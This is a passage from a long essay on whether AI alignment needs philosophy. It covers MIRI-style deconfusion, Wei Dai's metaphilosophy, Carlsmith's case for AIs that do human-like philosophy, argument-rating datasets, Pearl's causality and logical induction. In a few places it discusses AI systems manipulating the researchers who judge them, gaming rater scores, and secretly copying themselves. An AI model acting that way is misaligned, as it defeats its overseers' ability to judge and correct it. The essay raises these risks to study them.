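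Shimi replied that how much precision a concept needs depends on its application. A concept must be formal to go into a program, but alignment researchers had already learned a great deal from ideas that nobody had fully formalised. One of his examples was the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. People can use it without a formula to correct the mistaken assumption that a very intelligent machine would automatically be kind.

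The reader then accepted that people sometimes formalise too early and sometimes don't need to formalise at all, but maintained that a complete deconfusion will almost by definition allow a natural formalisation. Shimi agreed with nearly all of this, including that someone who has totally deconfused a concept should be able to write it down as a mathematical model or a program. His only objection was that deconfusion can be useful before that point.

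On this account, the two camps disagree about when to stop. Bensinger calls Pearl's theory of causality a case of deconfusion, so he would count Muehlhauser's main example of turning philosophy into mathematics as a success for his own side. But when to stop makes a large practical difference, because defining every concept an AI depends on may take a researcher decades, while settling a particular argument may take a month.

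Shimi probably also conceded too much. In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* he had rejected the idea that confusion is the lack of a mathematical model, since people have no such model for many things they are not confused about. Somebody can understand that "bald" has no exact boundary, and a formula that supplied one would misrepresent the word. If "agency" or "values" are like this, clear thinking about them might reveal that there is no single definition to find. That could satisfy someone who wanted to remove a confusion, but not someone who needed a formal goal.

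### Checking whether anyone is less confused

A more damaging objection is that outsiders cannot easily tell whether this research is succeeding. Soares acknowledges that people have to judge MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations of what the new understanding makes possible. When he says that MIRI has succeeded at deconfusion before, he adds "according to me, at least". Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, told MIRI's readers that without the concept of deconfusion she would find most of its efforts inane.

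Soares notes that resolving a confusion is hard to present as an impressive result, because the new insight usually sounds obvious once someone has stated it. He knew of no venue in AI where researchers could publish a paper saying that they used to be confused about something and are now slightly less so. He also apologised for his own academic papers, which he thought explained poorly what he had been confused about.

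Shimi thinks deconfusion is easier to test than most formal work on fundamental questions. The meaning of a vague intuition can shift whenever someone criticises it, but a handle is fixed, so other people can check whether it fits the original intuitions and helps with the application. They can judge a language by whether researchers can use it to build the handles they wanted, and a translation in much the same way.

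The goal-directedness case partly supports his view. Shimi had committed to a specific formula, so Wentworth could identify a specific fault in it, and Shimi changed his mind. The case is less reassuring about handles that are stories or lists of examples, because nobody can test those as Wentworth tested the formula, by adding 90 to every score. How well others can check usefulness also depends on the application. If a researcher wants to predict which systems will resist being switched off, others can eventually see whether the predictions are right. If the application is curiosity, or an AI that does not yet exist, the researchers remain the main judges of their own success. Shimi applied the same standard to his account of deconfusion, which he said had not yet proved useful enough to serve as a definition.

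Wentworth could help only because the definition was public. In the 2018 update, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares argued that half-formed ideas would be little use to others, just as most scientists did not need Faraday's notebooks once they had Maxwell's equations. He also worried that a better understanding of optimisation might help people build more powerful AI, and he reported that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about that risk. He accepted that MIRI would get less outside criticism and that donors would find its work harder to assess. He also said that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem and that a paper on it would be out soon, or at least eventually.

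## The case for AI systems that reason well about philosophy

The researchers described so far mostly expect people to do the difficult philosophy, either by writing definitions for a machine or by clearing up their own confusions before anyone builds one. Others agree that alignment depends on philosophy but doubt that people will finish the work in time. They want AI systems that can reason well about philosophical questions, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Developers could then leave many answers open.

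### Wei Dai's route to metaphilosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, came to this view after trying to solve the problems directly. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he recalls that at about 20 he thought probability theory, combined with a Solomonoff-style preference for simple hypotheses, elegantly explained how science works. Then he ran into puzzles about copying and forgetting. For example, if you wake up beside an exact copy of yourself, how likely is it that you are the original? He and others made some progress but could not solve them. At about 25 he moved on to decision theory, which he saw as the source of probability theory, and the same thing happened. By 35 he was asking what philosophers are doing when they work on such questions, which is the subject of metaphilosophy.

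Dai doubts that a few people can finish the job because philosophy is extremely slow. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes it as what people do when they have a question but no established method for answering it. Mathematicians can end a dispute with a proof that others can check, but philosophers answer arguments with counterarguments, and the exchange may never settle the question. People have worked on some of these problems for thousands of years, and Dai thinks someone who spent a lifetime on one would still have little chance of justified confidence in the answer.

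Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise what it has already printed. The computer counts as solving a problem if it eventually prints the right answer and never changes it. For example, a program could print "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", then check the even numbers one by one and change its answer if it finds an exception. Its final answer will be right, but somebody watching the screen may never know whether the current answer is the final one. Dai thinks people are in the same position with philosophy.

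Dai fears that a powerful AI, or a civilisation of people and AIs, will act on mistaken philosophical ideas and waste most of the future's potential. An AI will meet situations unlike any in its training. When people face an unfamiliar question, such as whether insects or learning algorithms deserve moral concern, they sometimes notice that it is unfamiliar and feel confused instead of applying their usual rules. Dai wrote in 2019 that machine-learning systems lacked this response and extrapolated more or less at random. An AI could therefore obey its operators and still lead them badly wrong. In 2023 he said that, from a selfish point of view, he was a bit more scared of surviving into a dystopia run by an AI that was aligned "in some narrow technical sense" than of everyone dying.

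### Why Dai does not trust imitation

Training an AI on human philosophy might seem to solve the problem, since there is a great deal of it to learn from. Dai's objection starts from a simple model in which a person doing philosophy does three things:

1. They propose new ideas and arguments.
2. They evaluate the ideas and arguments they already have.
3. They change, as a result of all this, in ways that affect what they propose and how they evaluate it.

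Developers might train a model to evaluate arguments as people do, and then have a computer search for the arguments that score best. But this omits the other two activities. Dai thought in 2019 that there was too little data to learn how people come up with new philosophical ideas, and that nobody can observe the mental changes in the third activity. A model could match human judgements today and still reach conclusions that people would not reach after centuries of reflection.

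One reader suggested building a series of better models of philosophy and checking them against one another and against human reasoning that developers had kept out of the training data. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, that would be a reason to trust them. Dai replied that all the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test because nobody yet knows they exist. He wanted people to understand philosophy at least as well as they now understand mathematics or science. Failing that, he preferred to put excellent researchers and philosophers in a safe environment without time pressure and let them decide what to delegate. That second option has much in common with Christiano's formal goal, although Dai was not proposing a formula.

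In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, an early post, Dai pointed out that very few people had thought seriously about the subject, so there might be easy discoveries waiting. By 2023 he reported that he was not making much progress by himself and that almost nobody had joined him. He described four people he knew in AI safety. One expected the first aligned AGI to make it possible to copy human minds onto computers, and the copies could then do the philosophy. Another had an unpublished idea for making AIs philosophically competent but was too busy to discuss it. The third kept the topic at the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it important but was better at something else.

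A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* objected that "metaphilosophy" is so broad that thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it, which usually means the category is confused. He also thought that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep testing their ideas against reality. He expected to learn more about philosophy from building a company than from thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions building a company would answer, and the commenter replied that it had already helped him understand his own values. That is a reasonable claim about self-knowledge, but it is hard to see how running a company would show whether an insect's suffering matters.

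The commenter also suspected that there is no correct way to do philosophy, just as he thought there are no correct preferences. Another reader pointed out that this could make the work more urgent. A sufficiently intelligent AI might discover the right method if there is one, but otherwise people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand the reasoning over to AI.

### What Carlsmith accepts and rejects

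Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, takes up this possibility in an essay of 29 January 2026. According to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile published by a research organisation, he works at Anthropic on the constitution for Claude, the company's AI model, though he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, separates several claims that people run together when they call alignment a philosophical problem:

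| Claim | Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|
| An AI's values must be exactly right, because it will reflect on them without limit and then control the future | Rejects it, because developers should not aim to build such an AI |
| The concepts in an AI's instructions must survive unlimited optimisation | Rejects it, because they only have to survive the optimisation the AI actually applies |
| People must first settle questions such as consciousness and metaethics, or at least the procedure for settling them | Rejects it, because people only need to take the next few steps well |
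| Alignment may need a lot of research that experiments and formal methods cannot easily check | Accepts it |
| Advanced AIs must extend human concepts to new cases in ways that people would endorse | Accepts it, and thinks that failure could sometimes be catastrophic |

He denies that an AI's values must be exactly right because he thinks this standard belongs to a particular plan, in which people build an AI they would trust as dictator of the universe. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions, do not go rogue, and strengthen the institutions through which people work out what kind of future they want. A small error in such an AI's values would not necessarily decide everything that happens afterward.

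The point about optimisation directly answers arguments like Leake's, which test a goal by imagining an oracle with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky had argued that people could not even build an AI that maximises paperclips, because it would seek out borderline objects that it counts as paperclips but they do not. If its designers told it to ask people what counts, it would find borderline cases of "ask" and "people". Carlsmith agrees that this type of problem is real, but he expects less trouble from an AI that treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour than from one that tries to be as honest as possible, because maximising pushes a concept towards its strangest cases. He admits that limits also have a weakness, since an AI may look for the nearest action that its rules do not forbid. His answer also works only if developers can tell how hard an AI is optimising.

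Carlsmith adds that many philosophical mistakes are survivable. People disagree about whether a fetus is a person and whether a particular remark was dishonest, so some of them must be wrong, yet society still functions. Borderline cases also often matter less. Someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, because whatever makes the case doubtful also makes it less like the life they care about. Nobody needs a subtle theory to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or secretly copy itself to another computer.

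### Manipulation and "human-like" philosophy

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a concept that an AI could get catastrophically wrong. People care a lot about not being manipulated, but they have only a rough idea of what counts. Brainwashing obviously does, while emotional rhetoric may or may not. A highly capable AI will be able to predict people's reactions far better than any parent or advertiser can. It may predict that people will say yes if it explains a choice one way and no if it explains it another way. Asking them which explanation is fair does not help, because the AI's phrasing of that question could also sway their answer. In other cases there may be no time to ask, or the situation may be too complicated for a person to understand.

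The AI therefore has to extend the concept by itself. Carlsmith thinks much of philosophy consists of doing this well. A philosopher proposes an analysis, such as "knowledge is justified true belief", and tests it on unusual cases. Suppose you look at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Your belief about the time is true and you have a good reason for it, but most people would say you don't know the time. The philosopher then revises the analysis, or sometimes rejects the intuition, until the two agree. Philosophers call the result "reflective equilibrium". Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when they want a system to behave well on inputs unlike its training data.

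Carlsmith says "human-like" instead of "correct" because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. If people ask whether they may use pigs in medical experiments, their existing moral practices might not determine a single right answer. They may still care that an AI extends those practices the way they would. Teaching this would be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching mathematics. Carlsmith recognises that people differ in how they reflect, as they do in their values, and leaves open whose philosophy an AI should use.

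A human-like AI might still have a slightly foreign idea of honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", and extend it by a slightly foreign method, "schmilosophy". It could nonetheless behave honestly wherever honesty matters. But he thinks there is less room for error in difficult cases such as manipulation, where small differences between concepts may change the answer.

He divides the challenge into capability and disposition. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the capability, because a superintelligence would know how people would extend their concepts. The harder task is to make an AI disposed to reason that way itself, since it may understand how people would reason without doing the same, just as a fraudster may understand what an honest person would do.

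Carlsmith would collect examples of excellent philosophical reasoning, especially by people who had to apply a principle to a new situation, and train AIs on them. He would also have experts judge the AIs' reasoning, study how the AIs change their views after reflection, and examine their internal processes. He hopes to use earlier AIs, which are safe enough for less delicate work, to help with later, more delicate steps. But he worries that those earlier AIs may already be able to manipulate the researchers who rely on them.

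### Dai's reply

Dai replied in the comments on Carlsmith's essay on 30 January 2026, the day after it appeared. He welcomed the attention to the subject but thought Carlsmith had underemphasised the difficulties. He doubted that existing methods can overcome slow, expensive human feedback and the lack of a final standard to check it against. He also thought human judgements stop being a safe guide once a superhuman system optimises for them. Techniques for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors had been underwhelming so far, he wrote, and philosophy poses special difficulties for them. An AI might also look philosophically competent without having learned every important part of human philosophy.

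Dai's remaining objection was to "human-like" as a target. Philosophers disagree so much, even within one tradition, that many of their beliefs must be wrong, as must many of their methods. Developers would apparently have to impose their own tradition on everyone else, reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, or find some compromise. Dai found none of these acceptable. Carlsmith had compared choosing whose philosophy to use with choosing whose values to use, but the comparison only shows that alignment researchers already have a similar problem.

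The two also disagree about what should come first. Carlsmith thinks people can build safe AIs first and use them to improve at philosophy. Dai fears that AIs will become better than people at most things while their philosophy remains poor, and that by then it will be too late to stop. In a follow-up he described one narrow way out, in which the AIs realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why this is a reason to pause. He expected them to lack this understanding by default as well, though it might be easier to teach. He returned to this worry in a 2026 interview with Forethought, which covered whether wisdom in the most advanced AIs must lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

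Carlsmith is more convincing about goals than about timing. No one has to finish philosophy first if nobody builds an AI to rule the universe. But his plan depends on people being able to recognise good philosophical help when an AI offers it, and most of Dai's objections are reasons to doubt that they can.

### Ruthenis's attempt to define the method

A formal account of philosophical reasoning would help researchers build AI systems that reason well about philosophy. Thane Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* tries to formalise the method of philosophy while leaving its answers open. It won a prize in a 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, held by the research organisation AI Impacts.

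Ruthenis notices that successful philosophy often becomes a separate field. Physics began as natural philosophy, and economics grew out of moral philosophy. In each case somebody separated one part of the world from the rest, so that a physicist, for example, no longer needed to know any psychology. He proposes that philosophical reasoning is the search for such divisions. The product is an "ontology", a small set of concepts that describes everything in some domain and supports accurate predictions about it.

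To make this mathematical he borrows an idea from John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about a system, and let H be a higher-level description of it. H is a good candidate if knowing it makes the detailed facts approximately independent of one another:

P(L₁, L₂, … | H) = P(L₁ | H) × P(L₂ | H) × …

Suppose a bag contains coins that all have the same bias, and you think it equally likely that they land heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Before any toss, the chance that the second coin lands heads is 50%. If the first coin lands heads, that chance rises to 82%, because you now suspect that the coins are biased towards heads. If you had known the bias from the start, the first toss wouldn't have changed your estimate for the second. The bias is H, and once you know it you can study each coin separately. Ruthenis's own examples include a spinning gear, whose fragments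 share a material and a speed of rotation, and a collection of trees, which share whatever makes them trees.

Ruthenis uses this to distinguish philosophy from other difficult thinking. Someone who already has H can work out what it implies for the details, or the reverse, as an engineer does when she turns the specification of a nuclear reactor into instructions for manufacturers. This can take great skill, but Ruthenis does not count it as philosophical reasoning. He does count finding H in the first place, even when a physicist or an interpretability researcher does it.

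The equation is too weak by itself, because a complete list of every detail also satisfies it. Once you know everything, you can't learn more about one detail from another. Ruthenis deals with this informally by requiring an ontology to be compact, but he leaves open how to trade compactness against accuracy and how to choose the facts that go into L. He suggests that people find H by generating possibilities half at random and discarding the bad ones, using shortcuts that he cannot yet specify. So he describes what a successful philosopher produces, but gives no procedure that a programmer could use to produce it.

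Ethics shows how much the choice of L matters. Ruthenis suggests that people can start from particular moral reactions, such as disliking theft and cruelty, and abstract from them to a general value, such as not wanting to hurt others, and then to the values of a society. But they have to decide whose reactions to include, and he mentions leaving out violent criminals. He accepts that an "ought" enters at this point. The critics of Christiano's formal goal complained that its value judgements were hidden in implementation decisions, and the same complaint applies here.

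Ruthenis expects any generally intelligent AI to become a competent philosopher, because an agent that cannot form new concepts would struggle in an unfamiliar world. He judged in 2024 that language models could not do this, but they have improved a great deal since. Like Carlsmith, he does not think competence is enough. If excited operators tell their new AI to solve world hunger, it could carry out the order in many very different ways. An AI that understands all of them might still not consider whether wiser operators would have given the order, unless someone had designed it to.

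### Checking philosophy without agreed answers

Developers improved AI systems quickly in mathematics and coding partly because a computer can check the results. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog concedes in *Can AI do philosophy?* that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable, but argues that AI could still become good at philosophy.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) try to get around the lack of agreed answers in philosophy by rating arguments instead of conclusions. Nobody knows whether utilitarianism is true, but people on both sides can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good. Agreement is easier when they know what the objection is responding to. For example, an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is nearly irrelevant if the utilitarian has said she is only considering finite worlds.

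The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short positions on topics such as decision theory, ethics, politics and AI safety. Human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, and whether its claims are correct. They also scored how clear it is, how much of it is irrelevant, whether it keeps to a single issue, and its overall quality.

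One of the positions claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie has a moral obligation, an "ought", to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie really does have this obligation.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes and would be true even if her belief were false. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. According to another critique, the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 accepted the first critique, rating it 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a typical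 failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without much thought.

They compared several models' ratings with those of Emery Cooper, who had rated almost everything in the dataset. Generally more capable models tended to judge arguments better, which supports Carlsmith's expectation that this ability will come. But letting models reason at length before answering did not typically help, although long reasoning had led to rapid progress in mathematics. The models tested were all available by September 2025.

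*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses part of the same dataset to check how well other trained models judge arguments. It sets out the score as a formula. If the human rater found the critique reasonably clear, the model's loss is

0.5 × (error in overall quality) + 0.2 × (error in centrality × strength) + 0.1 × (error in clarity) + 0.1 × (error in correctness) + 0.05 × (error in irrelevant material) + 0.05 × (error in single issue).

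A loss of 0 means perfect agreement with the rater, and 1 is the worst possible. Cooper gave the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 1 for centrality and 0 for both strength and correctness. Claude Opus 4 also gave it 1 for centrality, so its errors on strength and correctness alone would add 0.28 (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1) to its loss.

The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters sometimes agree about how good an argument is overall but divide the credit differently between the two. For example, four people rated a critique of approval voting, a system in which voters can support as many candidates as they like. Their strength scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores were all between 0.27 and 0.35.

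This is encouraging, but the raters were a small group who worked together and discussed their largest disagreements. Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. A low loss therefore shows that a model judges much as she does, and a philosopher from another tradition might have judged differently. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model could score well for meaningless reasons. For example, the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak, so a model might simply learn to recognise the style.

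*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) tracked philosophers' attitudes to AI over three years and had reviewers rate philosophical texts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Between 2023 and 2025, the AI texts improved until they scored above the average for professors and philosophers with doctorates on several measures. Over the same period, the philosophers became more critical of AI and agreed that it had insurmountable limits in original insight. They may have been prejudiced, since they knew in the interviews that they were discussing AI. But the ratings also did not measure some things they valued, such as a writer's willingness to challenge a question's premises. These results are compatible with Dai's earlier warning that an AI could seem philosophically competent and still lack something important.

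Researchers can test a model on philosophy without knowing the correct answers by asking whether it reproduces human opinion. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compares AI responses with a survey of physicists and philosophers about scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe the world as it really is. It checks whether the AI responses have the same spread of views as the human ones. A good match would help someone who wants an AI to represent the full range of human philosophies. It would not show that the AI reasons well, because the AI would have to reproduce people's mistakes in the same proportions.

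Researchers can also take a philosophical view as given and test what a model does with it. In law, judges with the same statutes and precedents can reach different decisions because they disagree about what law is. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark with separate tasks for understanding legal philosophy and applying it in legal reasoning. Separating them is sensible because a student may be able to define a theory of law and still not see what it implies for a case.

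All of these tests measure capability more than disposition. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that philosophy has no experimental method to reproduce, only reasoning to evaluate, and that an AI can produce an argument "that no agent stands behind". A model that writes an excellent essay on manipulation might not follow its own conclusions when it talks to a customer. To find out, researchers would have to observe how it behaves when manipulation would be useful to it.

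Checking a model's philosophical reasoning requires explicit criteria, but not formal definitions of concepts such as goodness or knowledge. The raters' numerical scores record human judgements, and no theorem about good philosophy follows from them. The scores are adequate for comparing models, but training a model to get high scores is risky because the model may find arguments that impress the raters for bad reasons. Wentworth raised the same worry about Shimi's formula for goal-directedness, and an informal rating is no safer than a formula in this respect.

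Raters might also reject good philosophy because it is unfamiliar. In notes to another interview, Forethought asks whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, and lists the danger that selecting against conclusions that seem weird would lock in something mediocre. Raters in a society that accepted slavery might have given low scores to the best arguments against it.

Manipulation is the hardest case to check, because the AI may be able to influence the people who judge it. Carlsmith therefore wants to examine how an AI reasons as well as what it concludes. But researchers who look inside a model for good philosophical reasoning need some understanding of what such reasoning looks like, which Dai has been unable to find.

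## What a formal definition keeps and loses: causality and logical uncertainty

Researchers on both sides agree that a mathematical definition can help people think, but they disagree about how much of an informal idea is kept when a definition replaces it. Philosophers argued about this long before alignment research existed, and their arguments help in judging Judea Pearl's theory of causality and MIRI's theory of logical uncertainty, which both sides cite as examples.

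### Explication and changing the subject

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. He judged the replacement by four standards:

- **Similarity:** people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though Carnap allowed considerable differences.
- **Exactness:** explicit rules say how to use it.
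- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people to state general laws or prove theorems.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other three standards allow.

One of Carnap's examples was the word "fish". People once used it for any animal that lived in the water, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales. Carnap thought this was worth the departure from the old usage because many more general truths hold for the animals in the narrower group.

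Carnap thought nobody could prove an explication correct. The original concept is vague, so there is no exact fact about whether its replacement matches it, and people can only ask whether the replacement is satisfactory and better than its rivals. He also wanted people to explain informally what they meant by a concept, with examples, before defining it.

P. F. Strawson objected, in an essay for a 1963 volume on Carnap's philosophy, that an exact scientific replacement for an ordinary concept does not help someone who is puzzled by that concept. To offer one, he wrote, is "to change the subject". He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a man who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

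Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes, and a constructed language is like a microtome, a machine that cuts thin slices of tissue for a microscope. Nobody should criticise a constructed language for being less versatile than ordinary language.

Whether a definition changes the subject therefore depends on what somebody wanted to know and on who is harmed when the definition leaves cases out. Zoologists could stop counting whales as fish without hurting anybody. But if developers give an AI an exact definition of "consent" that leaves out some of the cases people care about, the AI will treat people differently in those cases.

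### Pearl's theory of causality

Pearl represents causes with a graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For example, a fall in air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and brings storms, so arrows run from pressure to both the reading and the storm. A low reading is therefore a reason to expect a storm, but not if you pushed the needle down with your finger. Pearl writes the probability of a storm when you see a low reading as P(storm | low reading), and the probability when you force the reading low as P(storm | do(low reading)). Ordinary probability theory has no notation for the second.

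The graph also shows how to calculate the second kind of probability. Each variable has a rule for how its probabilities depend on its direct causes. Setting a variable by hand overrides its rule, because its usual causes no longer control it, but leaves all the other rules unchanged.

A well-known set of medical data shows why this matters. Charig, Webb and colleagues published it in the *British Medical Journal* in 1986, in a comparison of treatments for kidney stones, and Julious and Mullee used it in *Confounding and Simpson's Paradox* (1994) to illustrate a statistical trap. Treatment A was open surgery. In treatment B, surgeons removed the stone through a small puncture. The table shows how often each succeeded:

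| Stones | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 2 cm) | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B on both small and large stones, but B did better overall. This happened because large stones are harder to treat, and three quarters of the patients given A had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of those given B.

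Suppose that the size of the stone affects both the choice of treatment and the chance of success, and that no other variable affects both. The graph then has arrows from size to treatment, from size to success and from treatment to success. The probability of any combination of the three is

P(size) × P(treatment | size) × P(success | treatment, size)

To find out what would happen if doctors gave everyone treatment A, you delete the middle term, because size no longer influences the treatment. This leaves

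P(success | do(A)) = P(success | A, small) × P(small) + P(success | A, large) × P(large)

Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones. For treatment A the formula gives 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49, or about 83%. For B it gives 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49, or about 78%. The adjustment almost exactly swaps the two treatments' overall figures, and A is the better treatment.

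You can't tell from the figures alone that you should make this adjustment. If the same figures came from a trial of two drugs, and the rows recorded whether each patient's blood pressure was low or high after treatment, the arrow would run from treatment to blood pressure. Drug B would do better overall partly because it lowered more patients' blood pressure, and adjusting for blood pressure would wrongly remove that benefit. The unadjusted figures would correctly show that B was the better drug. Doctors know which graph applies to kidney stones because a stone's size is determined before treatment.

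The graph also simplifies what happened to the patients. The open operations took place between 1972 and 1980, and the puncture operations between 1980 and 1985. If hospitals improved in some other way over those years, the date of treatment also affected success, and the formula above leaves it out. People can use Pearl's mathematics to work out what follows from a graph, but they need other knowledge to justify the graph itself.

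You can sometimes infer part of the graph from data. Suppose a machine tosses two coins and rings a bell if at least one lands heads. The coins are independent. But if you hear the bell and see that one coin shows tails, you know that the other shows heads, so the coins become dependent once you know whether the bell rang. If the bell influenced the coins instead, you would expect them to be correlated until you took the bell into account. A computer can therefore work out from the records alone that the arrows point towards the bell, if it assumes that no independence in the data is a coincidence and that no hidden variable is involved.

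### Why both sides claim Pearl

Pearl's theory of causality was Muehlhauser's main example of philosophy that became mathematics and then software. In his essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser describes the original problem as "how we could learn what causes what". Pearl showed that people can sometimes learn this from data alone, so the mathematics kept what mattered in the problem as Muehlhauser stated it.

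Bensinger counts the same achievement as deconfusion rather than mere formalisation, and the history of the kidney-stone puzzle gives him some support. Statisticians had known about such reversals since the early twentieth century and knew how to calculate the adjustment. In 1951 Edward Simpson, after whom the paradox is named, pointed out that similar figures can require either the separate tables or the combined one, depending on the story behind them. But statisticians had no general way to say which feature of the story determines the right choice. The distinction between seeing and doing provides one, and a doctor can understand that distinction without any notation.

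Bensinger also suggested that Muehlhauser wanted to stop people from seeing formal and informal work as opposed, and from assuming that analytic philosophers own every topic they have discussed.

In a 2016 remark quoted by Rice and Manheim, Yudkowsky went further than Bensinger. He expected any technique that people could adapt for a safe AI to have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, that would look obvious afterwards. He contrasted the simple core of causal models with the complexity of what Pearl proved about them, and predicted that the "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later". If he is right, most of a theory's theorems matter for alignment only by helping researchers find and check its core.

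Pearl's theory still leaves out some of what people mean by causation. David Hume asked what causation is beyond one kind of event regularly following another. Pearl does not answer this, because arrows and interventions are already causal notions. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright sums up the general point as "no causes in, no causes out". Strawson's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who offers Pearl's graphs as an answer to Hume, but not against Muehlhauser, who had a different question in mind.

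Everyday judgements about what caused a particular event have also proved difficult to formalise. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. People say that Suzy broke the bottle, but if you intervene to stop her throw, Billy's rock breaks it anyway. By a simple test of what an intervention would change, her throw made no difference. Joseph Halpern and Pearl published a definition of this kind of causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern changed it again in 2015. The difficulty matters to a court deciding who should pay for the bottle, though doctors choosing a treatment can ignore it.

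### What finite factored sets add

When Bensinger praised Pearl, Shimi replied that a MIRI researcher had recently questioned part of Pearl's framework. He meant Scott Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets, published in 2021. Shimi read Garrabrant as keeping much of Pearl's work but arguing that it was missing something and made some unwarranted assumptions.

Pearl's method starts from a list of variables, such as treatment, size and success. Garrabrant thinks that whoever writes this list has already done much of the work. Consider two variables, X and Y, each of which is 0 or 1, with these probabilities:

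| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 1% | 9% |
| **X = 1** | 81% | 9% |

X and Y are correlated, and Pearl's method cannot show from two correlated variables alone which affects the other. But we can also describe the same four possibilities using X and another variable, Z, which is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they match. Z is 1 nine times out of ten whether X is 0 or 1, so X and Z are independent. A natural explanation is that X and Z were determined separately and together determined Y.

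Adding Z to the list does not help the usual methods much, because they assume that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow. That assumption fails when one variable is an exact function of two others.

Garrabrant turns the natural explanation into a theorem. A finite factored set is a finite set of possible worlds together with some "factors", which work like coordinates: one value for each factor picks out exactly one world. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper part of the other's. If the factors are independent of one another, two variables whose histories do not overlap must be independent, and two whose histories overlap can be independent only by coincidence. Without coincidences, the argument about X and Y is short:

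1. X and Z are independent, so their histories have no factor in common.
2. Anyone who knows Y and Z can work out X. Every factor in X's history is therefore in the history of Y or of Z.
3. None of them is in Z's history, so they are all in Y's.
4. The same reasoning with X and Z exchanged puts Z's history inside Y's as well. Y's history therefore contains factors that X's does not, and X comes before Y.

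The conclusion depends on exact independence, which no finite sample can establish, although methods based on Pearl's graphs have the same problem. It also concerns the order in which things become settled, which may differ from their order in clock time.

A statistician advising on kidney stones can safely ignore all this, because stone size and treatment are obviously sensible variables. The gap matters more for a machine that has to form its own variables from raw data, and for anyone who wants a theory of how it should do so. As with Solomonoff induction, researchers found the assumption because the earlier theory was precise enough for them to see where it entered. But by then people had been using Pearl's framework for about two decades and had built software on it, so practical success is weak evidence that a definition is complete.

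### Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows

The second example is logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes it using the case of not knowing whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even. Thinking for longer will help you find out, but observing the world will not.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. Let φ be the claim that this digit is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then φ follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. If one claim implies another, the laws of probability require the second to be at least as probable as the first. So an ideal reasoner must be as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

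It was also unclear what would count as a solution. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted in a good reasoner. For example, claims it gives a 30% probability should be true about 30% of the time, it should not be certain of anything that nobody has proved or disproved, and it should expect its future estimates on a hard problem to be better than its present ones.

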